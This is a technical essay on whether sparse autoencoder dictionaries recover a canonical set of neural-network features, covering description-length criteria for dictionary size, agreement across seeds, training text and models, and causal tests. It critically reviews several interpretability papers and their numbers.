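Suppose the nine coloured shapes are equally common, every colour and shape has strength 1, and the six feature directions are at right angles. A dictionary of six latents (one per colour and one per shape) and a dictionary of nine (one per coloured shape) both reconstruct every input perfectly, but their sparsity penalties differ.

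| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty per input | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Bits per input, if the coder knows what excludes what | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Bits per input, if each latent is coded separately | 5.51 | 4.53 |
| Directions to store | 6 | 9 |

Naming one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. With six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, a sender names one colour and one shape, which takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits. With nine latents, one for each coloured shape, the sender names one latent, which also takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

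Nine latents are therefore better if the objective is sparsity, but six are better if the objective is total description length, including the dictionary, because the messages are equally long and six directions take less space to store. In a layer with 768 dimensions, at 16 bits per number, the three extra directions take 36,864 bits.

The messages are equally long only if sender and receiver both know that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. Otherwise they have to code each latent separately. A latent that is on with probability p then costs an average of

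H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. The totals are 6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 and 9 × H(1/9) = 4.53. The nine latents now save 0.98 bits on every input, which pays for their larger dictionary after about 38,000 inputs. A description-length objective can thus select either dictionary, depending on what the coder knows.

Varying strengths break the tie differently. Suppose the strengths of colour and shape vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The six latents still reconstruct every input exactly, but each of the nine compound latents, such as "blue square", has a fixed ratio of colour to shape, so the nine leave about 17% of the variance unexplained. Using 27 latents, with three ratios for each coloured shape, reduces this to about 3%, but no finite number of compounds reduces it to zero with one latent active. The nine are therefore not an exact dictionary, though someone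 who tolerates a 20% error could still use them.

### What "canonical" could be relative to

The strictest definition allows only one dictionary, whatever size the researcher chooses. Shi and colleagues note that the researcher sets the size of an SAE, whereas the number of features is an unknown fact about the network. The best support for this definition is the theory of Peng and colleagues, whose uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries of different sizes. They draw an analogy with human languages, which differ in vocabulary but nearly all have words for "river", "red" and "five". Similarly, if some colours and shapes were much more common than others, a dictionary with too few latents for all six should contain the common ones rather than a new set of blends.

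A weaker definition allows one canonical dictionary per size. The smallest Gemini SAEs support this definition, because they agreed very well across seeds even though many of their latents were missing from larger SAEs. But size alone doesn't determine the best dictionary for the coloured shapes, as the next table shows for strengths fixed at 1.

| Latents | Allowed active | Best dictionary | Only one? |
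|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | Some coloured shapes share a latent | No, many ways of sharing tie |
| 6 | 2 | Colours and shapes | No, unless strengths vary |
| 9 | 1 | Nine coloured shapes | Yes |
| 9 | 2 | Nine coloured shapes, or colours and shapes with three latents to spare | No |

With nine latents, the answer depends on k, which is a reason to define "canonical" for each pair of dictionary size and k. This fits the evidence that a wrong k produces wrong latents at any dictionary size. But only one of the four pairs in the table has a unique best dictionary.

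Under a nested definition, every level of a hierarchy is canonical, including both "animal" and "bird", and a larger dictionary only reaches further down the tree. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues for such trees on the basis of description length. If half of all inputs mention an animal and a quarter mention a bird, encoding separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" takes 2 × H(1/4) = 1.62 bits. Encoding "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is on, takes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits. The tree activates more latents, so an objective based on sparsity alone would never select it.

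But the coloured shapes fit more than one tree. One starts with three colours and divides each by shape, and another starts with three shapes and divides each by colour. Both end in the same nine leaves. If colours happened to be stronger than shapes, every small SAE might learn colours first, and the colour tree would look canonical only because of that difference in strength.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size for each task by trying several and keeping the one that works best. For example, the question "Is it blue?" takes one latent in the six-latent dictionary and three in the nine-latent dictionary, while "Is it a blue square?" takes two in the six-latent dictionary and one in the nine-latent dictionary. The recommendation is sensible for someone with a practical problem, but it abandons the idea that the network determines the units. Leask and colleagues also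 acknowledge that their methods don't identify which size a given task needs.

### Choosing a size by description length

The minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, could make the choice of dictionary size less arbitrary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed defining features this way, as the "simplest factorization" of the activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to store but permits sparser codes, so the total description length may be lowest at some intermediate size.

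Ayonrinde and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The researcher fixes a tolerated error, trains SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels that meet it, and rounds the activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows. The researcher then computes the description length of each SAE's codes and keeps the SAE with the shortest. A simple upper bound for an input with k active latents out of D is

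k × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where B is the number of bits for each strength. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and B = 7, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376.

The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its code length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D where their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still has the shorter code, but by much less, and it reconstructs only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are lossless.

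They also worked out when using a compound latent takes fewer bits. Suppose blue and square each occur in a third of inputs. Separate latents take 1.84 bits to encode. Replacing them with "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue" always reduces the number of active latents, but it takes 2.03 bits if blue and square are independent. The compound version takes fewer bits only once more than about 62% of blue things are square. This threshold is about how often the two features occur together in the inputs, and the network could store blue and square in exactly the same way on both sides of it.

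Fel and colleagues used description length to compare their 288 DINOv3 dictionaries because reconstruction improved with every increase in size, active units or block dimension, and so couldn't rank them on its own. To set the tolerated error, they degraded DINOv3's activations until performance on other tasks suffered. Classification and segmentation hardly changed when 20% of the variance was lost, but depth estimation tolerated a loss of only about 10%. The tolerated error, and potentially the best dictionary size, therefore depends on the task.

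The bits needed to store a dictionary do little to limit its size. With 32,768 single latents and 100 million inputs, the formula used by Fel and colleagues adds only 3.3 bits per input for storage, compared with 664 bits for identifying which 64 latents are active. A larger dictionary mainly increases the bits needed for identification. Each doubling adds about one bit per active latent, which the SAE must offset with a smaller error or fewer active latents.

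Leask and colleagues reported the sparsity and error of their GPT-2 SAEs, so we can roughly estimate where the minimum lies. The "code" column below uses the simple formula with B = 7. The totals add the bits needed to reduce each SAE's error to the largest SAE's error, assuming Gaussian errors spread evenly over either all 768 dimensions or half of them.

| Latents | Code | Total, error in 768 dimensions | Total, error in 384 dimensions |
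|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 584 | 1,066 | 825 |
| 3,072 | 788 | 1,068 | 928 |
| 12,288 | 904 | 1,041 | 972 |
| 49,152 | 958 | 991 | 974 |
| 98,304 | 1,035 | 1,035 | 1,035 |

If the leftover error is assumed to occupy all dimensions, the best dictionary size is 49,152, though its total is only 7% below the worst. If the error is assumed to occupy half of them, the smallest size is best, so the result depends heavily on this assumption. These SAEs also shared one sparsity penalty, which may not suit every size. The results provide no evidence of a natural dictionary size for this layer.

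Another approach builds size into the training objective. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, add a second penalty equal to the sum of each latent's largest activation across the data, so a latent that never fires adds nothing to it. For the coloured shapes, using nine latents instead of six lowers the ordinary L1 penalty by 0.59 on every input but raises the new penalty by 6.7, counted once for the whole dataset. Which size has the lower total penalty depends on the weights of the two penalties and the number of inputs. Zhao and colleagues derive the weights from a statistical model of the data, which avoids tuning them by hand but makes the chosen size depend on that model.

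### What a clear minimum would show

In synthetic tests, Anthropic researchers projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions and learned dictionaries of many sizes. The trade-off between error and total information was best when the dictionary size matched the true number of factors, where the curve seemed to "bounce". The researchers thought a bounce in real data would be significant evidence for real features.

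Ayonrinde and colleagues did find such a minimum in images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal error, small ones with many active latents learned dots and fragments, very large ones learned nearly whole digits, and the one with the shortest description learned pen strokes. But they trained these SAEs on the images themselves rather than on a network's activations, so the minimum reflects the structure of handwriting. A study of a language model should compare the trained network with a randomised copy, since a minimum at the same dictionary size in both would probably come from the text.

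A minimum in description length would be good evidence for a preferred level of detail if it appeared only in the trained network and stayed at the same dictionary size under several tolerances and coding schemes. Several separate minima would fit a hierarchy with several preferred levels. Neither result would show that the dictionary is unique, because different dictionaries of the best size could still have equal description lengths, as they do for six latents with fixed strengths. If the curve were flat, description length couldn't select a size, but some other test might still identify atoms.

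### Whether relative canonicity is too easy

Almost any objective has a best solution at each dictionary size. If that solution is unique, it counts as canonical under a size-relative definition, even when the data have no natural parts. Consider points spread evenly along a line. The best division into two clusters is at the midpoint, and the best division into three is at one third and two thirds. Each division is unique, and every careful researcher would find it, even though the line has no natural division into halves or thirds.

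The same worry applies to SAEs. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analysed an objective that counts active latents and reconstruction error but not dictionary size. Under simplifying assumptions, including perpendicular concepts of fixed strength, they proved that an SAE whose latents each represent one concept satisfies

error + active latents = average number of concepts present.

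For the coloured shapes, the right-hand side is 2. An SAE with separate latents for colours and shapes therefore has an error of 1 with one active latent and zero with two. An SAE with a latent for each of the nine colour-shape compounds has zero error with one active latent. In a small experiment, Mencattini and colleagues initialised an SAE's latents close to the true concepts and found that training turned them into mixtures. How much an optimal SAE mixes concepts depends on how often they occur together, so agreement between seeds on such mixtures would be weak evidence about the network.

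One way to account for the network itself is to describe its computation instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) does this by defining a network's mechanisms as the parts of its weights that give the shortest description of its behaviour on each input. The level of detail still depends on how the description is encoded. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) groups small pieces of weights into larger components, and the researcher chooses a setting that balances the description length for a single input against the description length for the whole dataset.

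A better reply to the objection is that unique solutions at different sizes needn't fit together. When a line is divided into equal parts, the middle third crosses the boundary between the two halves, so the thirds don't subdivide the halves. If independently trained SAEs of many sizes formed one consistent tree, with each latent dividing cleanly into latents of the next size, that would be a real finding, because the ordinary training objective doesn't require it.

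A test for nesting should include dictionary sizes that are not double one another, such as 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000. Researchers usually double their dictionary sizes, but doubling the number of clusters on the line always produces a perfect hierarchy, because quarters fit inside halves. Nesting is also uninformative if the method produces it whatever the data. The first ten principal components always include the first five, and Matryoshka SAEs nest by construction, even in the version in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that draws the nested sizes at random for each batch.

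Existing results don't establish a consistent tree. The parent–child pairs that Peng and colleagues found all come from one large dictionary, so they aren't evidence that levels learned separately agree.

### Making a size-relative claim testable

Researchers can test whether a dictionary is canonical for its size only if they state what must stay the same and what may change. These requirements differ between definitions of "canonical".

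| Definition | What to state in advance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One absolute dictionary | How common a latent must be before it has to return | Common latents change with size at every reasonable k |
| One per size | The size and the range of k | Latents change with the seed, or with k inside that range |
| One per size and k | Both numbers and the sparsity rule | Latents change when only the seed does |
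| Nested family | Which latents should divide, and into what | Levels cross, or separate runs give different trees |
| Chosen by task | The task, the score and the tolerated error | Different dictionaries score equally well |

Every version should also name the layer and the text, and include the same measurements on a randomised network. If description length is used to choose the dictionary size, the researcher needs to give the coding scheme and plot the full curve of description length against dictionary size, since the position of a shallow minimum means little.

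Training SAEs of nearby sizes is an especially informative way to test a claim that a dictionary of 16,384 latents is canonical. If SAEs with 14,000 and 19,000 latents each learn a somewhat different dictionary that is equally reproducible across seeds, then 16,384 is special only because the researcher chose it. If all three SAEs learn the same 13,000 latents, the claim no longer needs to be relative to dictionary size.

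## Agreement across training data, architectures and models

An SAE learns from one network's activations on one collection of text. If its latents are the network's own parts, an SAE trained on different text that activates the same parts should learn the same latents. It is less clear whether a second network should have those parts too, and comparing two networks raises a technical problem that doesn't arise within one.

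### One network, different text

Peng and colleagues kept each embedding model fixed and changed only the text used to train the SAE. They split 12 datasets into two groups twice, once by whether a dataset draws on Wikipedia and once at random. These four groups and the full collection, which adds a large multilingual dataset, made five training sets. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and k = 64.

Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of training sets at a cosine of 0.7, and 22% to 61% matched by activation. The recovery principle also predicts that the latents common in both texts should be the ones that match. To check this, the researchers measured how often each latent fired in the text where it was rarer. A matched latent fired more often by this measure than an unmatched one 84% to 93% of the time. This result also makes shared starting weights an unlikely explanation for the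 matches, because they would mostly preserve rare latents, which training has fewer chances to move.

However, most of the training sets overlap. The Wikipedia set and one of the random halves share 31 million embeddings, 74% of the first and 84% of the second. Only two of the ten possible pairs share no dataset, so those two are the fairest test.

As a baseline, Peng and colleagues fitted principal components to each training set. At most 15% of the components matched across sets, and the median was 1%. They conclude that similarity between the texts doesn't by itself explain the agreement between SAEs. The comparison supports this conclusion, but principal components are a weak baseline. When many components have nearly equal variances, a small change in the text can change the directions of all of them. For example, if two components have variances of 1.00 and 0.99, and a change of text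 adds a covariance of 0.01 between them, both rotate by 32 degrees.

K-means cluster centres would be a harder baseline, since a cluster of texts about tennis could reappear in a new collection whether or not the network has a tennis atom. It would also help to know what share of latents reappear in an SAE of this size when only the seed changes. If that share is between Gemini's 87% at 4,096 latents and 55% at 32,768, then changing the text removes some of the agreement but leaves much of it.

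### Why two networks' directions don't line up

Suppose a second network represents exactly the same features as the first, with the same strengths, but in rotated coordinates. If R is the rotation, then

f′(x) = Rf(x) = (RA)z(x).

A rotation R changes every direction a_i to Ra_i, but each atom is still active on the same inputs and the angles between atoms stay the same. In the plane example, a rotation of 90 degrees moves a₁ from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the cosine between the feature's old and new directions is 0. The rotation needn't affect the network's output, because later layers can read from the rotated directions. If two networks have different widths, as Gemini and Nemotron do, we can't compute the cosine between their directions.

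To compare latents across two networks, a researcher can ignore their directions and correlate their activations on shared inputs, or estimate the rotation between the networks' activation spaces. Let the rows of H and H′ be the two networks' activation vectors for the same inputs, with the means subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes ‖H′Q − H‖. If the singular value decomposition of H′ᵀH is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. This method requires equal widths, and it can't correct for one network stretching some directions more than the other does. A researcher can also train one dictionary on several networks, so that each latent has a direction in each network.

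### A match too good for rotated networks

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted rotations between separately trained transformers. These were tiny networks that check bracket sequences and nine runs of Pythia-70M with different network seeds. McCann trained an SAE on each network, matched the decoder directions, and applied one network's SAE to another network's activations. The table gives the range across layers inside the networks.

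| Measure | Bracket networks | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of matched decoder directions | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Variance explained in the other network | Below 0 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| The same, after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a latent's activations in the two networks | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| The same, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

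A negative explained variance means that the SAE does worse than always predicting the average activation. The dictionaries agree almost completely by cosine similarity, but one network's SAE is useless on the other's activations until they are rotated. McCann concludes that the networks have the same features up to a rotation, and that cosine similarity doesn't reflect the mismatch because only the encoder reads from the wrong coordinates.

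The explanation of the cosines can't be right, because a rotation also changes the decoder. If the second network's activations are Rh, its SAE must produce vectors in the rotated coordinates, so its decoder should be RW_dec. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 latents would have a cosine of about 0.18. A mean above 0.9 shows that the decoders agree in coordinates that the networks don't share.

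The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same weights and their decoders barely moved. This is an inference, because McCann doesn't state the SAEs' seeds, but it fits the small amount of data. The Pythia SAEs were trained and evaluated on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 activation vectors. When Liu trained SAEs on a single small transformer, reconstruction levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between decoders was still rising after 1,000 passes and ended at 0.73. It would be strange for independent SAEs on different networks to agree better than that after much less training. Good reconstruction doesn't show that a decoder has moved far from its start either, since Korznikov and colleagues achieved it with frozen decoders.

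Rotating the second decoder back before computing the cosines would test this directly. The cosines should rise if the networks share features, and fall sharply if the SAEs only share a starting point. McCann reports the cosines only without the rotation. Another check is whether matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. The surest check is to retrain the SAEs from different seeds.

The restored reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the bracket networks, random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as the rotated activations. The SAE will therefore reconstruct nearly any set of vectors with that mean and covariance, including vectors with no features in them.

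The correlations between activations are more informative, because unrelated latents would score near zero. After rotation, 15% to 51% of the Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. That is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but it is far from the near-total agreement that the cosines suggest.

In an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks for particular scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are uniformly random. For Pythia, the mean distance ‖R − I‖ was 31.99, compared with √(2 × 512) = 32.00 for a random rotation. But ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), so this only shows that the diagonal entries of R add up to about zero. A matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place has zeros on its diagonal, so it would pass this test. Its eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle, so it would also pass McCann's other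 main test. McCann ruled out simple reorderings of the coordinates, but these two tests can't rule out every structured rotation.

Even a single network's coordinates move during training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, ‖R − I‖ was 16.81, which by the same formula gives an average cosine of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated image. Features that the network kept throughout would therefore only just match at the usual threshold of 0.7. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann considers it the most doubtful part of the work.

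### Matching latents by when they fire

If two networks have the same atoms in different coordinates, their activation vectors are f(x) = Az(x) and f′(x) = A′z(x). A and A′ can have different numbers of rows, but the strengths z(x) are the same. Peng and colleagues called such shared features "platonic atoms" and looked for them in Gemini and Nemotron by correlating the activations of latents on 89.2 million texts.

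With 131,072 latents in each SAE, about 11,000 pairs (8% of each dictionary) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) matched at 0.5. The matched latents include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and the half-angle identities of trigonometry. The number of matches increased with dictionary size, but the matched share generally fell.

These percentages probably understate what the networks have in common. The search considered only the most promising candidates for each latent, so it may have missed some matches. Nemotron received at most 256 tokens of each text and Gemini up to 10,000 characters, so on long texts one network may not have received the passage that activated the other's latent. The 0.7 threshold is also strict. In one pair with a correlation of only 0.35, both latents respond to explanations of what a term usually refers to. The SAEs are also unstable,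 so we would need to compare two SAE seeds on Gemini alone in the same way to know how far 8% is below the ceiling.

Shared starting directions can't explain these matches, because the two spaces have different dimensions and the comparison doesn't use directions. The 11,000 pairs are therefore better evidence of something common to the two networks than the much higher cosine similarities for Pythia.

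In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared five pairs of language models, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. The models in each pair had to share a tokenizer so that their activations could be compared token by token. They matched each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own, then tested whether the matched latents' decoder directions were arranged similarly in both models.

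The comparison used two measures that don't depend on rotation. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well the main axes of variation in the two sets of directions align. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether latents far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For almost all pairs of layers after the first, the SVCCA score was higher than for random pairings, with p-values of at most 0.01. The RSA scores were much lower, though many were also significant. Groups of latents for a single topic, such as emotions, were more alike across models than the dictionaries as a whole.

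A low p-value here shows only that pairing by activation is better than pairing at random. It doesn't measure what share of the latents have a counterpart. Lan and colleagues also removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their top five tokens. This raised the scores, as one would expect from discarding pairs that looked different.

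The comparison of the Pythia models used 30,000 tokens for dictionaries of 32,768 latents. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about three times in that sample, and two latents that each fire once, on the same token, have a correlation of exactly 1. The researchers found that different amounts of text didn't change the results drastically, so the small sample may have little effect on the overall scores, but it would make a claim about any particular rare latent much less reliable.

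Lan and colleagues also found that some sets of latents with fairly high activation correlations had low SVCCA scores, so latents can have correlated activations without similar geometry. A hierarchy could cause this, because part of a parent latent's direction can move into its child's without changing when either latent fires. They call the features they found weakly universal and note that different SAEs don't consistently learn the same ones.

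### One dictionary for several networks

Training a single dictionary on several networks removes the need to match latents afterwards. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the equations for a sparse crosscoder, which computes one code from the activations of two models, A and B:

ẑ = ReLU(W_enc^A h^A + W_enc^B h^B + b_enc)

ĥ^A = W_dec^A ẑ + b_dec^A, and likewise for B.

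Here ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent has one activation but two directions, one for each model. This design builds in some of the agreement, because a latent can fire due to model A's activations alone and still contribute to the reconstruction of model B's activations.

*SPARC* (2025) imposes agreement more strongly. It makes the same latents active for every model and adds a loss for reconstructing each model's activations from another model's code. If a code from model A reconstructs model B well on new inputs, the two must represent much of the same information. But the latents firing together is no longer evidence of agreement between the models, since the design requires it.

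*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) offers a slightly more independent test. It used adapters to map activations from different language models into a common space, then trained a single SAE with 32,768 latents on the mapped activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. The SAE left 13.2% to 14.5% of the variance unexplained for those four models, and 10.6% for OLMo, which was not used to train it. For 590 selected latents, the inputs that most activated each latent in different models had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.569.

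The OLMo result shows that the dictionary can be used with a new model. However, OLMo scored better than the models the SAE was trained on, so the score may reflect the simplicity of the adapted activations more than shared features. The score also leaves out anything the adapter failed to transfer.

To use a joint dictionary as evidence, a researcher should also train a separate SAE for each network, with the same number of latents and the same k, and measure how much worse the joint dictionary reconstructs activations in each network's original space. If it reconstructs them almost as well and most of its latents are active in every network, the networks probably have similar sparse structure. The second condition is needed because a large dictionary might reconstruct well by reserving some latents for each network. The researcher would still have to train the joint dictionary from several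 seeds, because a dictionary that fits five networks may be one of many that do.

### What shared text can produce without learning

SAE latents can also match across two untrained networks. A random linear layer changes the directions of the features in a sparse input but keeps their strengths, so two such layers with different weights would give the same input's features unrelated directions but identical strengths. If SAEs recovered both dictionaries, every latent would match by activation, entirely because of the shared input. Real networks aren't linear, but this possibility means that matching by activation needs a control with untrained networks as much as matching by direction does.

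Heap and colleagues recommend such baselines, together with measures of how abstract a latent is. These measures are especially useful here because a latent for mechanical bearings might only detect the word "bearing", which any network receives from the text. A researcher could train an SAE on plain word counts for the same texts and remove every matched pair that also matches a latent in that SAE. If most of the 11,000 Gemini–Nemotron pairs remained, the shared text would be a much less convincing explanation for the matches.

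The SAE's sparsity penalty can increase the agreement between features found in two networks by favouring the same compound features in both, even if both networks compute with the separate parts.

### Which comparison isolates the cause

"Different data" can refer to the text that trained the network, the text that trained the SAE, or the text on which the researcher compares latents. The experiment with Wikipedia and other datasets changed only the SAE's training text. Gemini and Nemotron differ as networks and in their training, but the SAE training text and comparison text are nearly the same for both. To find out why two networks agree, a researcher should keep those two texts fixed and change one thing about the networks at a time.

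| Comparison | Networks' training text | Architecture | What a fall in agreement would point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network seed | Same | Same | Chance in training |
| New training text | Different | Same | What the networks learned from |
| New architecture | Same | Different | How the networks are built |
| Trained against untrained | None for the untrained pair | Same | Training as a source of the agreement |

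Training networks with the same architecture on different text is the best way to find out how much of their agreement comes from the text. Training networks with different architectures on the same text isolates the effect of architecture. If they still agree, that is good evidence that the architecture didn't cause the agreement, but the text still could have. Comparing Gemini with Nemotron can't separate the effects of text and architecture, because the models differ in many ways at once.

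*PolyPythias* already provides material for the first row of the table, with 45 extra training runs of Pythia that cover nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Agreement between runs with different seeds gives a ceiling for the other comparisons. If 40% of latents match between two runs that differ only in seed, then a 35% match between different architectures would be a small drop. Each comparison also needs several SAE seeds per network, because otherwise SAE instability could be mistaken for a difference between networks.

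Text in the same language always has a lot in common, so changing the text never removes this cause completely. A researcher could instead give two networks the same inputs but different tasks. One network would report each object's colour and shape separately, and the other would give each of the nine coloured shapes an arbitrary name. Keeping colour and shape separate in the later layers would help much less with the second task. If the SAEs for those layers still agreed, and interventions showed that the networks computed differently, the agreement would have to come from the inputs or the SAEs.

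### Whether a canonical basis has to be universal

A canonical basis is defined for a single network, so other networks don't have to share it. A network trained on chess and one trained on protein sequences could each have a unique, complete and atomic dictionary with no features in common. Even two networks trained on the same text might divide it into different features because one is larger or because they reached different solutions early in training. A failure to find universality therefore counts directly only against the stronger hypothesis that atoms are the same in every network.

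Universality isn't sufficient to show that a basis is canonical either. Shared inputs and a shared SAE method can produce it, and networks can share compounds as easily as atoms. Matches also tend to cover only part of a dictionary. Even if the 11,000 matched latents in the Gemini SAE were all real atoms, we still wouldn't know whether the other 120,000 were, or whether the dictionary was complete.

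Agreement can still support the case for particular latents, and the support is stronger when the networks have less in common. If a latent has matches in networks with different architectures and different training text, has no match in their untrained copies, and can't be predicted from the words in the input, it would be hard to explain as an accident of one SAE or one network. But it might still be a compound. The latent for trade tariffs and protectionism, for instance, could combine separate features for trade, taxes and government policy that tend to occur together in whatever text a network is trained on.

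## Whether the network itself uses the directions

The tests so far study which activation vectors a layer produces. They could find a latent for trade tariffs in every SAE, across many networks, even if none of those networks used the latent's direction to predict anything. To learn what later layers do with the vectors, a researcher has to change the activations and measure the response, or examine the weights that process them.

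In the toy network of colours and shapes, the next layer might use colour and shape separately, or it might look up an arbitrary label for each of the nine coloured shapes. The activations entering that layer could be identical in both cases, so analysing them alone could not show whether the network computes with "blue" or with "blue square". Storing a feature can also take fewer resources than computing with it. Shi and colleagues review a proof that, for some families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

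### Replacing activations with reconstructions

The simplest test is to run the network up to some layer, replace the activation vector h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, and run the remaining layers. The rise in next-token prediction loss measures how much the network depends on what the SAE left out. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. An ordinary SAE with about 69 active latents raised the loss by 0.145 from a baseline of 3.139.

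A loss increase of 0.145 is hard to interpret alone, but it can be judged by finding the point in the network's training when its loss was equally high. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites a result of this kind for GPT-4. When one layer was replaced by the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model did only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute, which is strong evidence that the dictionary was incomplete.

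A low loss would be weaker evidence, because later layers receive only the sum ĥ. Two dictionaries that give the same reconstructions therefore give the same loss. In the toy network, the six separate latents, the nine compounds and the raw neurons would all pass perfectly. The procedure can test whether a dictionary is complete, but not whether it is unique or atomic.

### Switching single latents off and on

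Researchers can test a single latent with a narrower intervention, either ablation or steering. Ablating latent i subtracts ẑ_i d_i from the activation vector, where ẑ_i is the latent's activation and d_i is its direction. Steering adds a chosen multiple of d_i, usually on inputs where the latent is off.

Bal applied a recovery metric and a causal test to the eight-dimensional toy model, whose 22 represented features are known. The recovery metric was the absolute cosine between a feature's direction and the nearest decoder direction, with a passing threshold of 0.90. For the causal test, Bal presented each feature alone, ablated the matched latent, and compared the drop in that feature's output with the average change in the others. A feature failed the causal test if its matched latent never fired in 500 samples containing the feature, since ablating a latent that is already off does nothing.

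In a poor SAE with k = 13, 17 of all 22 features (77%) failed this test. The experiment paired each feature with its nearest latent, whether or not the pair reached the recovery threshold of 0.90. Bal wrongly reports the result as up to 77% of the features that passed the recovery metric. SAEs with these settings had recovered only about 11% of the features, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 failures as a pair above the threshold, at 0.92.

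Bal then retrained both SAEs with stricter control over numerical differences between runs. These results do describe features that passed.

| SAE | Passed the recovery metric | Passed, but the latent never fired |
|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

Recovery at k = 13 rose from about 11% to 82%. Bal says only that the new run reached different weights, which does little to explain such a large change.

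All five failures have the same cause. Features 1 and 8, for example, point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the same latent is the closest match for both. That latent points along feature 1, but because the metric ignores sign, it also counts as recovering feature 8, with an absolute cosine of 0.9997. Its activation can't be negative, so it stays off when feature 8 appears. A signed cosine would have rejected the match without any intervention. The study is therefore good evidence against unsigned matching, but much weaker evidence that correctly matched latents are often unused.

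Although the same latent is useless for detecting feature 8, steering along its direction affects the feature. Pushing backwards along the direction raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the average other output.

Bal also tried a published GPT-2 SAE on 83 concepts, each defined by 16 prompts. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with the concept's direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. Seven latents are too few to estimate a failure rate. It is more worrying that one latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, though estimating the directions from so few prompts may partly explain this.

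### Why mixtures of features also pass

A latent that passes a causal test may still be a mixture. For a small change δ in the activation vector, the change in some output is roughly g·δ, where g is the output's gradient. Suppose the output depends only on feature 1, so that g = a₁, and feature 2's direction a₂ is at right angles to a₁. A push of length 1 then has these effects:

- along a₁, 1;
- along the mixture (a₁ + a₂)/√2, 0.71;
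- along a random direction in 768 dimensions, typically about 0.036.

The mixture has about 20 times the effect of a random direction, so it would pass a test that used random directions as the control. A mixture has no effect only if the effects of its parts cancel. This also explains why SAEs whose decoder directions were kept near their random starting values could match trained SAEs at causal editing. Similarly, damage to next-token prediction, such as the damage from masking stable latents, shows that a set of latents matters, but not that each one is a single unit.

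Measuring several outputs helps distinguish the mixture from a₁. If a second output depends only on feature 2, pushing along the mixture changes both outputs, while pushing along a₁ changes only the first. But a researcher who measures only the output suggested by a latent's label won't see the change in the second output.

### Comparing directions with the weights that read them

A researcher can multiply a latent's directions by the network's weights to study it without waiting for it to fire. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) does this for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Multiplying the encoder direction by the token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate the latent. Multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token, shows which tokens the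 latent promotes. The paper also multiplies decoder directions by the next layer's query and key weights, which determine how much attention one position in the text gives another.

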